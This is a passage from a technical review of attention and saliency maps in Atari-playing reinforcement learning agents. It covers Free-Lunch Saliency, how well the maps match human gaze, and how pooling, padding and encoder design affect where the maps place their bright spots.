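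Displacement and blur don't explain it either, because a displaced or blurred spot still moves when the object moves. A query that selects mainly by position is a better candidate, since it produces the same map whatever is on the screen. The color scaling may add to the impression. George rescaled the maps so that the smallest weight is blue and the largest red, so a head with almost even weights can look strongly selective. Such a head passes on roughly the average of the grid, which can change with every car even though the map doesn't.

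These agents trained for far fewer steps than DeepMind's and had a different encoder, so their results don't refute the original maps. But they show that a map can be uninformative for reasons unrelated to which part of the frame each cell covers.

### Attention on empty screen

Some of S3TA's most interesting attention patterns serve a purpose even though they lie away from objects, which this report has so far treated as a possible sign of error.

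Mott and colleagues call one attention pattern a trip wire. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention accompany the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crosses one of them, the agent moves the other way. In Breakout, attention is spread around the ball at first and then narrows to a short line on its path. Once the ball crosses the line, the agent moves the paddle towards it. In both games, the trip wire is far enough from the ship or paddle to leave the agent time to react.

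The other pattern is path scanning. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention runs from the player along routes through the maze that it could take next. If a ghost is on a route, the agent chooses another one or the attention moves to a different route. The bright paths follow the corridors, which is mild evidence that the maps are well placed, because a constant shift of about a corridor's width would put the paths on the walls.

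An agent has good reasons to check an empty place. Knowing that no bullet is approaching or that no ghost is in the corridor is useful, and the agent can only learn this by looking where the bullet or ghost would be. A measure that scores maps by their distance from the nearest object would count both checks as errors.

Perturbation saliency has a similar blind spot, as Mott and colleagues point out, because it can't reveal decisions based on something that is absent. Blurring an empty patch of black sky leaves it empty and black, so the saliency there is close to zero even if the agent depends on the patch being empty. On a working trip wire, the attention map and the saliency map should therefore disagree. (The corridors of Ms. Pac-Man aren't a clean example of empty screen, because many still contain pellets, and a blur removes those too.)

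This makes a misplaced spot harder to diagnose, since a trip wire, a remembered object and an object near the edge of a window can all produce a bright patch where there is no object. If no object lies within about 22 pixels of the spot in the current frame, and the inferred padding and two-layer encoder are correct, the cause can't be an object near the edge of a window, which leaves a trip wire or a remembered object.

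Mott and colleagues identified the trip wires by watching the agent play, which can't show whether a bullet crossing a wire triggers the dodge. The agent could be following the bullet with another head and dodge at the same moment. Pasting in a bullet, as they did with the fish, would be a better test. If the ship dodges when a bullet appears on the wire, but not when one appears equally close to the ship and off the wire, the agent is really looking at the wire.

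## Free-Lunch Saliency: coarse maps against fine maps

S3TA's grid is much finer than DARQN's, but the two agents also differ in memory, learning algorithm and training time, so comparing their maps can't isolate the effect of the grid. In 2019, Nikulin and colleagues came closer by adding the same attention module to a coarse encoder and a fine one, training both agents with the same algorithm on the same games, and comparing their scores and maps. They called the module Free-Lunch Saliency (FLS) because it was meant to provide maps without lowering the score.

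### Weights without a softmax

The module sits between the last convolutional layer and the layers that choose the action. Two small convolutional layers turn the features around a cell into one number x, and the cell's weight is

α = SoftPlus(x) = ln(1 + e^x)

The module then multiplies all of the cell's channels by α. This weight is always positive and has no upper limit, because it comes from SoftPlus, which gives 0.05 for x = −3, 0.69 for x = 0 and 3.05 for x = 3.

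SoftPlus computes each cell's weight from that cell's score alone, so a spot can't brighten just because a distant score dropped, as it can with a softmax. But a spot's brightness has no fixed meaning, because a weight of 2 on features of 0.5 gives the later layers the same numbers as a weight of 1 on features of 1. Region-Sensitive Rainbow avoids this by first scaling every cell's features to length 1, but FLS doesn't.

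To test whether normalisation hurts, Nikulin and colleagues also trained a version that divides the weights by their sum. It scored much lower in Ms. Pac-Man (3,409 against 5,421) and Seaquest (1,161 against 2,440), but higher in Space Invaders and about the same in BeamRider and Breakout. They took this as evidence against normalising, but the evidence is weak because the division also shrinks the features. The average weight drops to 1/49, and the smaller features may have slowed learning by themselves.

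The module's filters are 3 cells wide, so a cell's weight depends on a square of 5 by 5 cells. In the standard encoder, each cell's window is 36 pixels wide, and the windows of five neighbouring cells together span 68. An object outside a cell's window can therefore change the weight that scales that cell's features. A variant with filters one cell wide avoids this problem and scored about as well.

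### A coarse encoder and a fine one

The coarse encoder, Sparse, is the standard one with its 7 by 7 grid. The fine encoder, Dense, has filters and strides that keep the windows of its final cells small and close together.

The standard agent has 1.6 million connections between its grid and the next layer, but a finer grid of 40 by 40 cells with 64 channels would need 52 million. To fit in a graphics card's memory, the Dense agent sums each channel over the whole grid and passes on only the sums. It therefore differs from the Sparse agent in both its windows and this summing, and either difference could affect how well it plays.

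### Painting the whole window

Nikulin and colleagues drew their maps with a transposed convolution (a convolution run backwards) using a filter of ones. For the Sparse encoder, this adds each cell's weight to every pixel in the cell's 36 by 36 window, so the weights add up where windows overlap.

In the earlier example, where the cell in column 0 and row 1 has all the weight, the painted square contains the ball, which the block on a stretched map misses. The team considered this method a compromise between stretching the map and taking the derivative of the attention weights with respect to the pixels, which is more exact but extremely noisy.

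However, painting creates artefacts of its own. Suppose two cells in the same row, in columns 0 and 4, both have a weight of 1. Their windows cover pixels 0 to 36 and 32 to 68, so a strip 4 pixels wide appears twice as bright as the rest. A viewer might mistake the strip for a precisely located object, but it can be empty.

The method also brightens the middle of the screen, where more windows overlap. An agent with equal weights everywhere produces a map that is up to 25 times as bright there as in the corners. This is less than the factor of 144 for DARQN's reversed layers, but it matters for the comparison with human gaze below.

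### The scores

The team trained each design on six games with five random seeds, using the PPO algorithm for 50 million steps. Each trained agent then played 8,192 episodes, 512 in each of 16 parallel copies of the game, according to the team's code page, *free lunch saliency*. For comparison, the team retrained two earlier designs in the same way. DAQN is a version of DARQN without memory, and RS-PPO combines Region-Sensitive Rainbow's attention with PPO.

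| Game | Standard, no attention | Sparse | Sparse with sum | Dense with sum | DAQN (also sums) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 | 701 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 | 601 |
| Enduro | 3,832 | 5,094 | 1,918 | 2,114 | 2,191 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 | 3,111 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 | 1,453 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 | 2,096 |

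Sparse played about as well as the standard agent or better, so adding the module did not noticeably hurt performance. Its lead in Space Invaders is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13,230. Dense scored lower than Sparse in every game.

The column "Sparse with sum" separates the effect of the sum from that of the small windows. The sum alone lowered the Sparse agent's score in all six games, by 17 to 80 percent. Of the two agents that sum, the Dense agent did better in four games and worse in BeamRider and Space Invaders. The only large gap is in BeamRider, and it's weak evidence because RS-PPO scored just 583 there without summing. So most of the Dense agent's deficit seems to come from the sum, and small windows may not lower the score at all.

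Breakout doesn't distinguish the agents well. The bricks stop reappearing once the score reaches 864, and according to the code page, agents tend to get stuck in a cycle. When the team patched the game's memory so that the bricks always return, no agent's average score rose by more than 8 percent.

### What a sum throws away

Suppose the grid has only two cells, each with two channels. The first channel is 1 if the cell contains the ball, and the second is 1 if it contains the paddle.

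| Screen | Left cell | Right cell | Sum | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball left, paddle right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Left |
| Ball right, paddle left | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Right |

An agent that receives all four numbers can tell the screens apart, but no later layer can recover the difference from the sum. Attention doesn't prevent this loss. If the ball's cell gets a weight of 2 and the paddle's cell a weight of 1, both screens still sum to 2, 1. S3TA avoids the problem by attaching a position code to every cell. Nikulin and colleagues mentioned this solution but didn't try it.

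A real encoder probably loses less than the two-cell grid does. Its windows are large and overlap, so one cell often contains both the ball and the paddle, and a channel can record which is further left. Static scenery and padding also give clues about position. The FLS module must pad the grid with zeros to produce a weight for all 49 cells, so cells near the edge can get different weights from cells in the middle. Islam and colleagues showed that channels can still encode position after averaging over the whole grid, at least in networks trained to output it.

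DAQN's result in Breakout is also evidence that the sum does not explain every failure. DAQN sums over the grid, as the original DARQN does, but it scored 601 points to DARQN's 11. DARQN's low score must have come mostly from something other than losing the ball's position, perhaps its memory layer or its short training.

Summing also cuts the Sparse agent from 1.84 million parameters to 264,000, so its scores could have dropped because the network was smaller. Later work makes this less likely, but it also shows that scores can rise when positions are discarded. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) averaged each channel over the grid before the fully connected layers of a Rainbow agent, which discards the same positions as summing and removes the same connections. Scores improved over the full set of 60 Atari games,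 and the 2015 encoder benefited too. They attribute the gain to having fewer connections.

The two results conflict only if losing information about position always matters. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging also helps agents in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The paper notes that networks with averaging can keep some information about position, because convolutions can learn it from padding. Still, the sum seems to do some harm in attention agents. Nikulin and colleagues also added it to a variant of Sparse without the rectifier before the attention module, and the score fell in five of the six games, improving only in Seaquest, from 2,013 to 2,356.

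### Attention closer to the pixels

The standard encoder also has small windows in its earlier layers, and after the first layer each cell depends on only 8 by 8 pixels. An agent with attention there needs no sum, because the later layers shrink the grid anyway. When Nikulin and colleagues moved the attention module there, the scores held up (640 in Breakout, 4,976 in Enduro and 7,468 in BeamRider), but the maps tended to be less coherent than those of the ordinary Sparse agent.

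This result counts against a purely geometric explanation of unreadable maps. The windows were small, the drawing method put them in the right place, and the agents played well, but the maps became harder to read.

One likely reason is that an 8-pixel patch contains too little information to determine its importance. It may show only an edge or half a bullet, and even with the neighbouring patches, the module's input at this depth covers only 24 by 24 pixels. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in encoders for robot control, where earlier layers preserve location better but have less meaningful features.

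The other reason is that nothing forces the agent to be selective. If the module gives every cell a weight of 0.69, the agent is the standard one with its features scaled by a constant, and the later layers can ignore whatever doesn't matter. Good scores therefore don't show that the map is informative. The team suggested an entropy penalty as a remedy, the same idea the AI Safety Camp group tested on Region-Sensitive Rainbow's attention.

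They also tried a module after each of the three layers. The scores again held up in most games, but the maps were very blurry. The blur is unsurprising because the team added the three maps together, and their squares are 8, 20 and 36 pixels wide, so the large ones cover up the small ones. Separate pictures would have shown whether the first layer's map was sharp.

The Dense agent's maps, by contrast, were crisp. In Seaquest they highlighted individual objects, and the oxygen bar as it ran low. The Sparse maps were coarse but could respond to tiny changes. When a target a few pixels wide appeared at the left edge of the screen, the lower left corner of the map lit up, and in the next frame the agent turned to shoot. The same agent ignored targets near the top of the screen.

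### Comparing the maps with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues compared their attention maps with recordings of where people look, whereas most researchers judge such maps by eye. The recordings came from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which tracked the eyes of four amateur players in 20 games at 1,000 samples a second. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players had time to look around before each move. The average tracking error was 0.40 degrees, or about 3 rows of the game screen, which is precise enough to detect the displacement of up to 30 rows in a stretched 7 by 7 map.

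The team ran the recorded frames through the trained agents and scored the maps with three metrics:

- Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) averages the values of the standardised map at the points where the player looked, as Mousavi and colleagues did with clicks. Chance is 0.
- KL divergence is Σ f log(f/s), where f is the blurred gaze map and s the attention map, both normalised. It is 0 for a perfect match and large if the map is dark where the player looked.
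- Shuffled AUC is the chance that a point the player looked at in this frame is brighter than a point from another frame. Guessing gives 0.5. A map that merely highlights the usual places gains nothing.

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) showed that such metrics can rank the same maps differently because they treat misses, false alarms and viewing habits differently. The rankings differed here too. Each entry below gives NSS, then shuffled AUC.

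| Game | DAQN | RS-PPO | Sparse | Sparse with sum | Dense with sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34, 0.76 | 0.95, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.75, 0.61 | 1.39, 0.70 |
| Enduro | 0.59, 0.53 | 0.92, 0.55 | 1.59, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.54 | 0.63, 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.88, 0.60 | 0.94, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.62, 0.52 | −0.14, 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.49 | 0.80, 0.69 |
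| Space Invaders | 1.90, 0.68 | 1.78, 0.68 | 1.66, 0.66 | 1.57, 0.66 | −0.23, 0.42 |

No model was clearly the best. In Breakout, Dense had the best NSS, but DAQN had the best shuffled AUC and the best KL divergence (2.89, against 3.07 for Dense). The team wrote that all the models did better than random, but Dense has a negative NSS in two games, so that isn't quite true of these numbers.

The fairest test of resolution compares the two agents that both sum. The fine maps matched human gaze better in four of five games by shuffled AUC, and in three by NSS and KL divergence. But Dense also varied most between seeds. In Breakout, its NSS had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for Sparse. The team attributes this to the many more different maps a fine grid can produce.

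Summing changes the maps as well as the scores. With the same encoder and windows, it lowered the Sparse agent's NSS in Enduro from 1.59 to 0.25. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in robot control, where one encoder produced clearly different saliency maps depending on how the next step pooled its features. Summing may therefore explain some of the characteristics of the Dense maps.

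The NSS values also depend on the drawing method. If a Sparse agent gives all 49 cells equal weight, painting the windows makes the middle of the screen bright, and any gaze point in the central 36 by 36 pixels scores between 1.2 and 2.7. Such an agent could match or beat most of the values in the table in a game where people mostly look at the middle. Sparse fits this pattern in Enduro, where it has the best NSS of the five models but a shuffled AUC of only 0.53.

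At the other extreme, a Sparse map with all its weight on one cell scores 2.1 if the player looked anywhere inside the window. With a window 8 pixels wide, an equally correct map would score 10.5. Blur alone therefore limits the scores of coarse maps, even when they are right.

Zhang and colleagues' network, trained to predict gaze directly, reached an NSS between 4.7 and 8.4 in these five games. A simple motion detector scored 2.24 in Breakout and 1.73 in Seaquest, higher than any of the agents scored. Nikulin and colleagues used a smaller release of the data and pooled the gaze points from eight screens, but the gap between the agents and the gaze network is too large for these differences to explain.

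### Can gaze show where a map should be bright?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, argue that a player's gaze on an object is enough to show that the object matters, but that an object can also matter when the player doesn't look at it. People remember where things are and can attend to them without moving their eyes. They rarely look at their own character, for example, although an agent has to find it on the screen. Guo and colleagues therefore favour KL divergence, which mainly penalises an agent's attention map for missing places where the player looked.

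They compared gaze with perturbation saliency, which does not require placing a grid over the image, and still found only moderate agreement. The correlation was 0.17 for untrained PPO agents and 0.32 for trained ones, so more than half of the final correlation was present before training.

Agreement with human gaze also depended on how much the agents valued future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes an agent fairly short-sighted, saliency in Breakout was mainly on the ball. With 0.9999, it moved to the counter of remaining lives, which people seldom look at. The same method produced both maps, so a poor match with gaze is not by itself evidence that a map is misplaced.

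Another problem is that recordings of good players include parts of a game that an agent has never seen. Nikulin and colleagues tested their agents on these recordings anyway. Guo and colleagues instead trained a network to predict human gaze on the agents' own frames, and *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of how players sample the screen, does the same. This avoids unfamiliar frames but replaces measured gaze with a prediction.

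Gaze data could still help to measure placement if researchers scored the same weights twice, once on a stretched map and once with each weight at the centre of its window. The agent's strategy would be the same in both, so any difference in score would come from where the weights were drawn. Shuffled AUC would be the metric to use, because correct placement moves every spot towards the middle of the screen, which could raise the NSS score even if the spots were unrelated to what the player was looking at.

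## Pooling, padding and deeper encoders

The fine encoder in Free-Lunch Saliency had many cells with small windows. Other encoders with finer grids don't usually have small windows. Their extra layers, pooling and padding change which pixels influence each cell. The most popular successor to the 2015 encoder has 121 cells instead of 49, but many of them depend on the entire screen.

### What a pooling window throws away

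Consider four windows, each two cells high and two cells wide, in a single channel.

| Window (top row / bottom row) | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 0 / 0 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 0 / 0 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 2 / 2 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 8 / 8 8 | 8 | 8 |

Max pooling discards the maximum's position in the window, so the first two windows give the same result. It also discards the number of cells that responded, so the last window gives 8 too. Average pooling loses the location as well, and it can give one strong response the same value as four weak ones.

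Overlapping pooling windows lose less spatial information. Suppose windows three cells wide move two cells at a time along a row, covering cells 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. A lone peak in cell 3 appears in the first two pooled cells, while a peak in cell 4 appears only in the second. Windows two cells wide, moving by the same step, would give identical results for both peaks. So the overlap that splits an object between pooled cells also preserves its position, unless a stronger response nearby hides the peak.

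Agents can play well despite this loss. *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) shrank the grid with max pooling instead of strided convolutions and raised the performance of PQN, a recent agent, by 80 percent on 57 Atari games. It also changed the rectifiers and multiplied pairs of parallel layers together, so pooling may account for only part of the gain.

### What changes when an object moves one pixel

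In the seven-pixel row at the start of this report, moving the light two pixels only shifted the pattern one cell, from 6, 6, 0 to 0, 6, 6. Moving it one pixel changed the pattern to 0, 12, 0, which the network f may score quite differently.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with max pooling on a row that wraps around at its ends, using windows two cells wide with stride 2.

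| | Original row | Moved one cell to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Max pooling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Max pooling with blur | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

If f gives larger values higher scores, the original row produces two bright spots and the moved row an even attention map.

The last line of the table shows Zhang's remedy, blur pooling. Max pooling with a stride of two takes the maximum at every position and then keeps only every second result. Zhang inserts a small blur between these steps, here with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The two spots are still lost after the move, but the blur makes them fainter beforehand, so the output changes less.

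Blur pooling also spreads a small object over more cells. For a lone peak of 8, ordinary pooling outputs a single 8, but blur pooling outputs 2 and 6 in neighbouring cells, or 6 and 2 if the peak is one cell further left. The order of the two values records the position that ordinary pooling loses. The drawback for an attention map is that the object is now in two cells, and either could get the weight.

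In a deep image classifier, the widest blur that Zhang tried made the answers for two shifted copies of a photograph agree 2.1 percentage points more often and slightly raised accuracy. However, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that blurring only partly fixes the problem. For photographs unlike those in training, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20 percent chance of changing the classifier's first choice. This is probably because nonlinear steps such as rectifiers create new fine detail after the blur.

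### The IMPALA encoder has windows wider than the screen

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) presented a system for training agents on many machines at once. Many later agents adopted its larger encoder, which has 15 convolutional layers arranged in three blocks. According to Trumpp and colleagues, each block has a convolution, max pooling with stride 2 and two residual blocks. A residual block passes its input through two convolutions and adds the result to the input.

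The calculation below assumes that all filters and pooling windows are three cells wide. The parameter count confirms the filter width, since filters three cells wide give exactly the 626,256 parameters that Trumpp and colleagues report for their smallest version. Pooling has no parameters, so the count can't confirm the window width, but three is usual, and windows two cells wide would only reduce the final result from 141 pixels to 134.

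By the same sum as for the standard encoder, the three blocks give

1 + 2 + 2 + 4 × 4 = 21

21 + 4 + 4 + 4 × 8 = 61

61 + 8 + 8 + 4 × 16 = 141

In each line, the second and third numbers come from the block's first convolution and its pooling, and the last product comes from its four residual convolutions. The table gives all widths in grey pixels.

| | Cells per axis | Distance between cells | Block on the stretched map | Window |
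|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 7 | 8 | 12 | 36 |
| IMPALA, first block | 42 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| IMPALA, second block | 21 | 4 | 4 | 61 |
| IMPALA, third block | 11 | 8 | 7.6 | 141 |

The frame is only 84 pixels wide. Of the 121 cells in the final grid, 49 depend on every pixel in the frame, and even a corner cell depends on more than 70 percent of the pixels. An attention map from this grid would have smaller blocks than one from the standard encoder, but a small bright block could result from an object anywhere on the screen.

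In practice the influence is more concentrated than that. If every layer had equal weights, the route through all 15 convolutions would spread a cell's influence with a standard deviation of 15.9 pixels along each axis, while the route that bypasses all the residual convolutions would give only 5.3 pixels. The standard encoder's figure is 8.2 pixels, so grid size alone doesn't determine whether an IMPALA cell localises better or worse than a standard one. That depends on how much the trained network uses its residual convolutions. Pham and Cangelosi avoid the problem by placing attention ahead of an IMPALA encoder.

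When a cell's window covers most of the screen, a bright spot on the background of a Grad-CAM map doesn't prove that the background mattered. This also weakens Sokar and Castro's evidence that averaging each channel over the grid helps the network focus. They made Grad-CAM maps for two agents with this encoder, both with an enlarged layer after the grid. The ordinary agent's map highlighted irrelevant background, while the map of the agent that averages each channel highlighted important regions.

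Grad-CAM also suits the second agent. It averages the derivatives within each channel, which can hide differences between cells. Here that averaging loses nothing, because the agent's next step averages each channel, which makes all the derivatives within a channel equal. Part of the improvement may therefore come from how the map is drawn rather than from the agent.

### Uneven padding and blind spots

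Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *MIND THE PAD*, traced failures in a traffic-light detector to padding. The detector recognised a light in one frame of a road scene but missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. Averaging the detector's feature maps over many scenes revealed lines parallel to the edges that matched nothing in the images. The lines remained when the input was an image of zeros, and became more pronounced in deeper layers. In one band near the top, the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7 percent, but shifting the scene up or down made the light detectable again. Padding with mirrored border values instead of zeros removed the blind spot.

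Padding becomes uneven when a filter with a stride doesn't end exactly at the far edge. The filter then uses the zeros on the left and top but never reaches those on the right and bottom, and during training it adapts to the imbalance. To avoid this, every layer that shrinks the grid has to satisfy

input width = s(output width − 1) + k − 2p

with filter width k, stride s and padding p. Classifiers with five such layers usually receive photographs 224 pixels wide, which violates the condition in every one of them. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on images 225 pixels wide, adding no new image content, accuracy rose in all five, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

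The standard Atari encoder satisfies the condition, but Region-Sensitive Rainbow does not because of its extra pixel of padding. The IMPALA encoder violates it in two of its three pooling layers for frames 84 pixels wide. Frames 81 or 89 pixels wide would satisfy it.

The unevenness also affects where IMPALA's windows lie. With TensorFlow's "same" padding, the spare padding goes on the right and the final windows are centred at 8m + 3.5. With one cell of padding on both sides, a common choice in PyTorch, they are centred at 8m + 0.5. A stretched map is off by up to 3.3 pixels, at the right edge in the first case and at the left edge in the second. This error is small compared with the standard encoder's 12 pixels, but the same encoder displaces attention differently in the two libraries.

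Alsallakh and colleagues demonstrated blind spots in image models, not in game-playing agents. The effect may be weaker in IMPALA because its unevenly padded layers are max pooling layers, which ignore their padding instead of reading zeros. However, all 15 convolutions pad with zeros, and artefacts at the borders can accumulate even when the padding is equal on all sides.

In an attention agent, a blind spot would be a band of cells that always get low scores, whatever is in them. Breakout would be a good test because its paddle stays near the bottom edge. One could paste a ball at every position on an otherwise fixed frame, record the highest attention score each time, and repeat this with bricks and paddles. A drop in the same band for all three would suggest that padding is the cause, while the agent could have learned a drop that appears for only one kind of object.

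The standard encoder uses no padding, which avoids the problem of uneven padding but gives the edges of the screen much less influence on the output. Alsallakh and colleagues count the paths from each pixel to the output and call their uneven distribution foveation, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Foveation is most extreme without padding.

### Blur pooling and a 21 by 21 map

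One recent design addresses several of these problems. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, investigated which parts of the screen people use when they play, including things they remember or notice without looking at directly. They trained networks to predict the next action of a human player or a trained agent, and to mark the features needed for the prediction.

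Krauss and Yairi's encoder takes the usual four frames and produces a grid of 21 by 21 cells with 32 channels. It uses blur pooling to shrink the picture twice. Each cell of the stretched map covers 4 by 4 pixels of the greyscale input, or about 8 columns by 10 rows of the original screen. Krauss and Yairi write that the blur ensures shift-invariance. That claim is too strong given the evidence from image classifiers, but the blur should make the features jump less as objects move.

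A separate attention network gives every cell a weight between 0 and 1. The action predictor then receives

F_B = Ψ_T F_T + √((1 − Ψ_T)(1 − Ψ_S)) F_S

where F_T holds the features of the current state and Ψ_T its attention map, while F_S and Ψ_S come from another state chosen at random. Where the current weight is 1, the true features pass through unchanged. Where it is 0, features from the other state replace them, unless that state's own map marks them as important. Half-hearted weights mix the two and mislead the predictor, so training pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. A further penalty limits the average weight to a chosen level, such as 5 percent. In Free-Lunch Saliency, an even map costs the agent nothing, but here it would break the limit.

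The attention network and the action predictor are separate but train together on a shared loss. Krauss and Yairi argue that the separation keeps the maps from being artefacts of the prediction task. That seems optimistic, because the attention network learns where to put its weights from the prediction error.

They compared the maps with a network trained on the Atari-HEAD recordings to predict where people have recently looked. They reduced the gaze maps to the 21 by 21 grid using convolutions with the encoder's filter widths and strides and all weights set to 1, so a gaze point counts towards every cell whose window contains it. This is a sensible precaution because the comparison is made on the grid, where displacement on the screen can't affect it.

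The alignment score is

a = Σ_i Ψ_i Γ_i / mean(Ψ)

where Γ_i is the predicted share of gaze in cell i. A random map scores 1. Across six games, the maps from human play averaged 3.26 and those from agent play 2.49, a difference that was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). The human maps were also sparser in most games. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they used 6.6 percent of the cells and the agent maps 11.2 percent.

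Sparseness can raise the score, though. Suppose the 20 cells with the most gaze hold 20 percent of it and the next 20 hold another 10 percent. A map of the first 20 cells scores 4.4, and a map of all 40 scores 3.3. But sparseness can't be the whole explanation, because Freeway had one of the largest gaps even though both kinds of map had the same target there, 4 percent.

Krauss and Yairi imitated the actions of other researchers' agents without examining the agents' networks. The agent maps therefore show which features are enough to predict an agent's action, but the agent may have used other features.

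### Distant context and distant content

The attention network in this design can use information from the whole screen. Its four dilated convolutions cover a wide area of the grid, and it also receives each channel's maximum and average over all cells. A car at the top of the Freeway screen can therefore change the weight on the chicken at the bottom.

The features that the weight multiplies don't pass through these layers. If the filters and blurs are three cells wide, each feature vector depends on only a 21-pixel window. A bright cell at the chicken therefore passes on information about the chicken and its immediate surroundings, even if a distant car made it bright.

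In an IMPALA grid, the feature vector at the chicken's cell can include information about the distant car, so the later layers would still receive that information if only this cell were kept. Distant context makes it harder to explain why a cell is bright, whereas information about distant objects in the feature vector makes it unclear what the bright cell contains. A viewer can't tell from the map alone which of these is happening.

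Krauss and Yairi showed how much information can remain outside the bright cells by training new agents on masked features. One group received only the cells kept by the human maps, 16 percent on average, and the other received the remaining 84 percent. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an unmasked agent scores 1, the first group scored 1.10 and the second 0.68. The first group's lead over the unmasked agent was not significant. In Freeway, the agents with the inverted mask did about as well as the others. This may be partly because the windows overlap, so an object in a masked cell also affects the features in neighbouring cells.

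### Is the position still in the channels?

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's features to test whether they contain a quantity, such as the ball's horizontal position. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used linear probes on 22 games. They took the true positions from the console's memory and probed a vector of 256 numbers that summarises the whole screen. The probe's F1 score is 1 if it makes no errors.

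On frames from trained agents, the probes averaged 0.27 on features from PPO-trained encoders and 0.38 on features from the same encoder with random weights. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.11. Training for reward therefore seemed to make the game's state harder to read from the features, though Anand and colleagues call this result preliminary.

Low probe scores do not show that the agents had lost track of the objects. In Pong, the probe on the agent's features scored 0.09, but the agent that supplied the frames won its games 21 to 0. The probe must predict one of up to 256 exact values, and a prediction that is off by one pixel counts as completely wrong. An agent can also encode, for example, whether the ball is above the paddle without encoding either position in a form that a linear classifier can read.

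When Anand and colleagues trained the same encoder directly on the correct labels, it scored 0.65 for small objects such as balls and missiles and 0.83 for the player's character. The architecture of an Atari encoder therefore allows it to preserve fairly exact positions if it is trained to do so.

More recently, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. Linear probes for the ball's position in Pong reached an R², the share of the variation they explain, of 0.97 and 0.98. These scores are less precise than they sound, because if the ball is equally likely to be anywhere along an axis, knowing only which quarter it is in gives 0.94. A small nonlinear probe of IRIS reached 0.995, which corresponds to dividing the axis into about 14 parts. IRIS represents the screen as a 4 by 4 grid of tokens, so its features record position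 more finely than its grid. However, a simulator has to draw the ball in the right place, so these results may not carry over to agents, which only have to choose good actions.

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) found that agents tended to learn faster when a probe could more accurately read the arrangement of a picture puzzle from their encoders. The correlation between probe accuracy and the number of steps needed was −0.81. This may not carry over to Atari, because solving the puzzles requires exact positions.

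These probes don't settle the question for attention maps because they use features that combine information from the whole screen. A more useful test would probe the 64 channels of a single cell for the ball's offset within that cell's window. If the probe could recover the offset, researchers could use it to move the map's bright spot to the ball.

Trumpp and colleagues moved the characters in a Procgen game across a fixed background and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed a lot with an ordinary IMPALA encoder and much less with global averaging over the grid. Taking the global maximum helped less, and averaging down to a 2 by 2 grid fell in between. Averaging raised scores most in games where the view doesn't follow the player. These results are indirect evidence that absolute position may matter less for good play than one might expect,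 though the distances between the characters stayed the same when they were moved.

In Atari, Sokar and Castro also found that global averaging worked better than taking the global maximum, and suggest that an average retains more information. Oddly, they cite *Hadamax Encoding* as a similar approach, even though Kooi and colleagues argue against averaging at this point, saying it smooths out the most important features. But the results don't conflict, because Hadamax takes the maximum over small neighbourhoods and keeps the grid, so the next layer still receives a separate value for each place.

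### Sparse in tokens or sparse in pixels

In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to ignore most of the screen in the hope that they would do better in unfamiliar levels. If such a policy really used only a few pixels, its attention map would be easy to place.

The sparsity begins only after the convolutions, though. An ordinary convolutional encoder turns the screen into a grid of feature vectors, or tokens, and adds a code for each token's position. Self-attention layers then relate the tokens to each other. For every pair i and j in layer l, the network samples a mask M_ij that is either 0 or 1, and a 0 removes that relation. Information can also reach a later layer by skipping one, so the number of remaining routes between tokens is given by the product

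A = (M_L + I) … (M_2 + I)(M_1 + I)

where I is the identity matrix. After a last step that combines the tokens into one output, a penalty pushes the share of open routes towards a target, usually 5 percent.

In unseen levels of Dodgeball, a Procgen game, the sparse agent scored 10.95, compared with 3.85 for the same design without masks and 4.86 for a version that masks individual pixels before the encoder. The gain was small in Maze, where the agent needs most of the picture.

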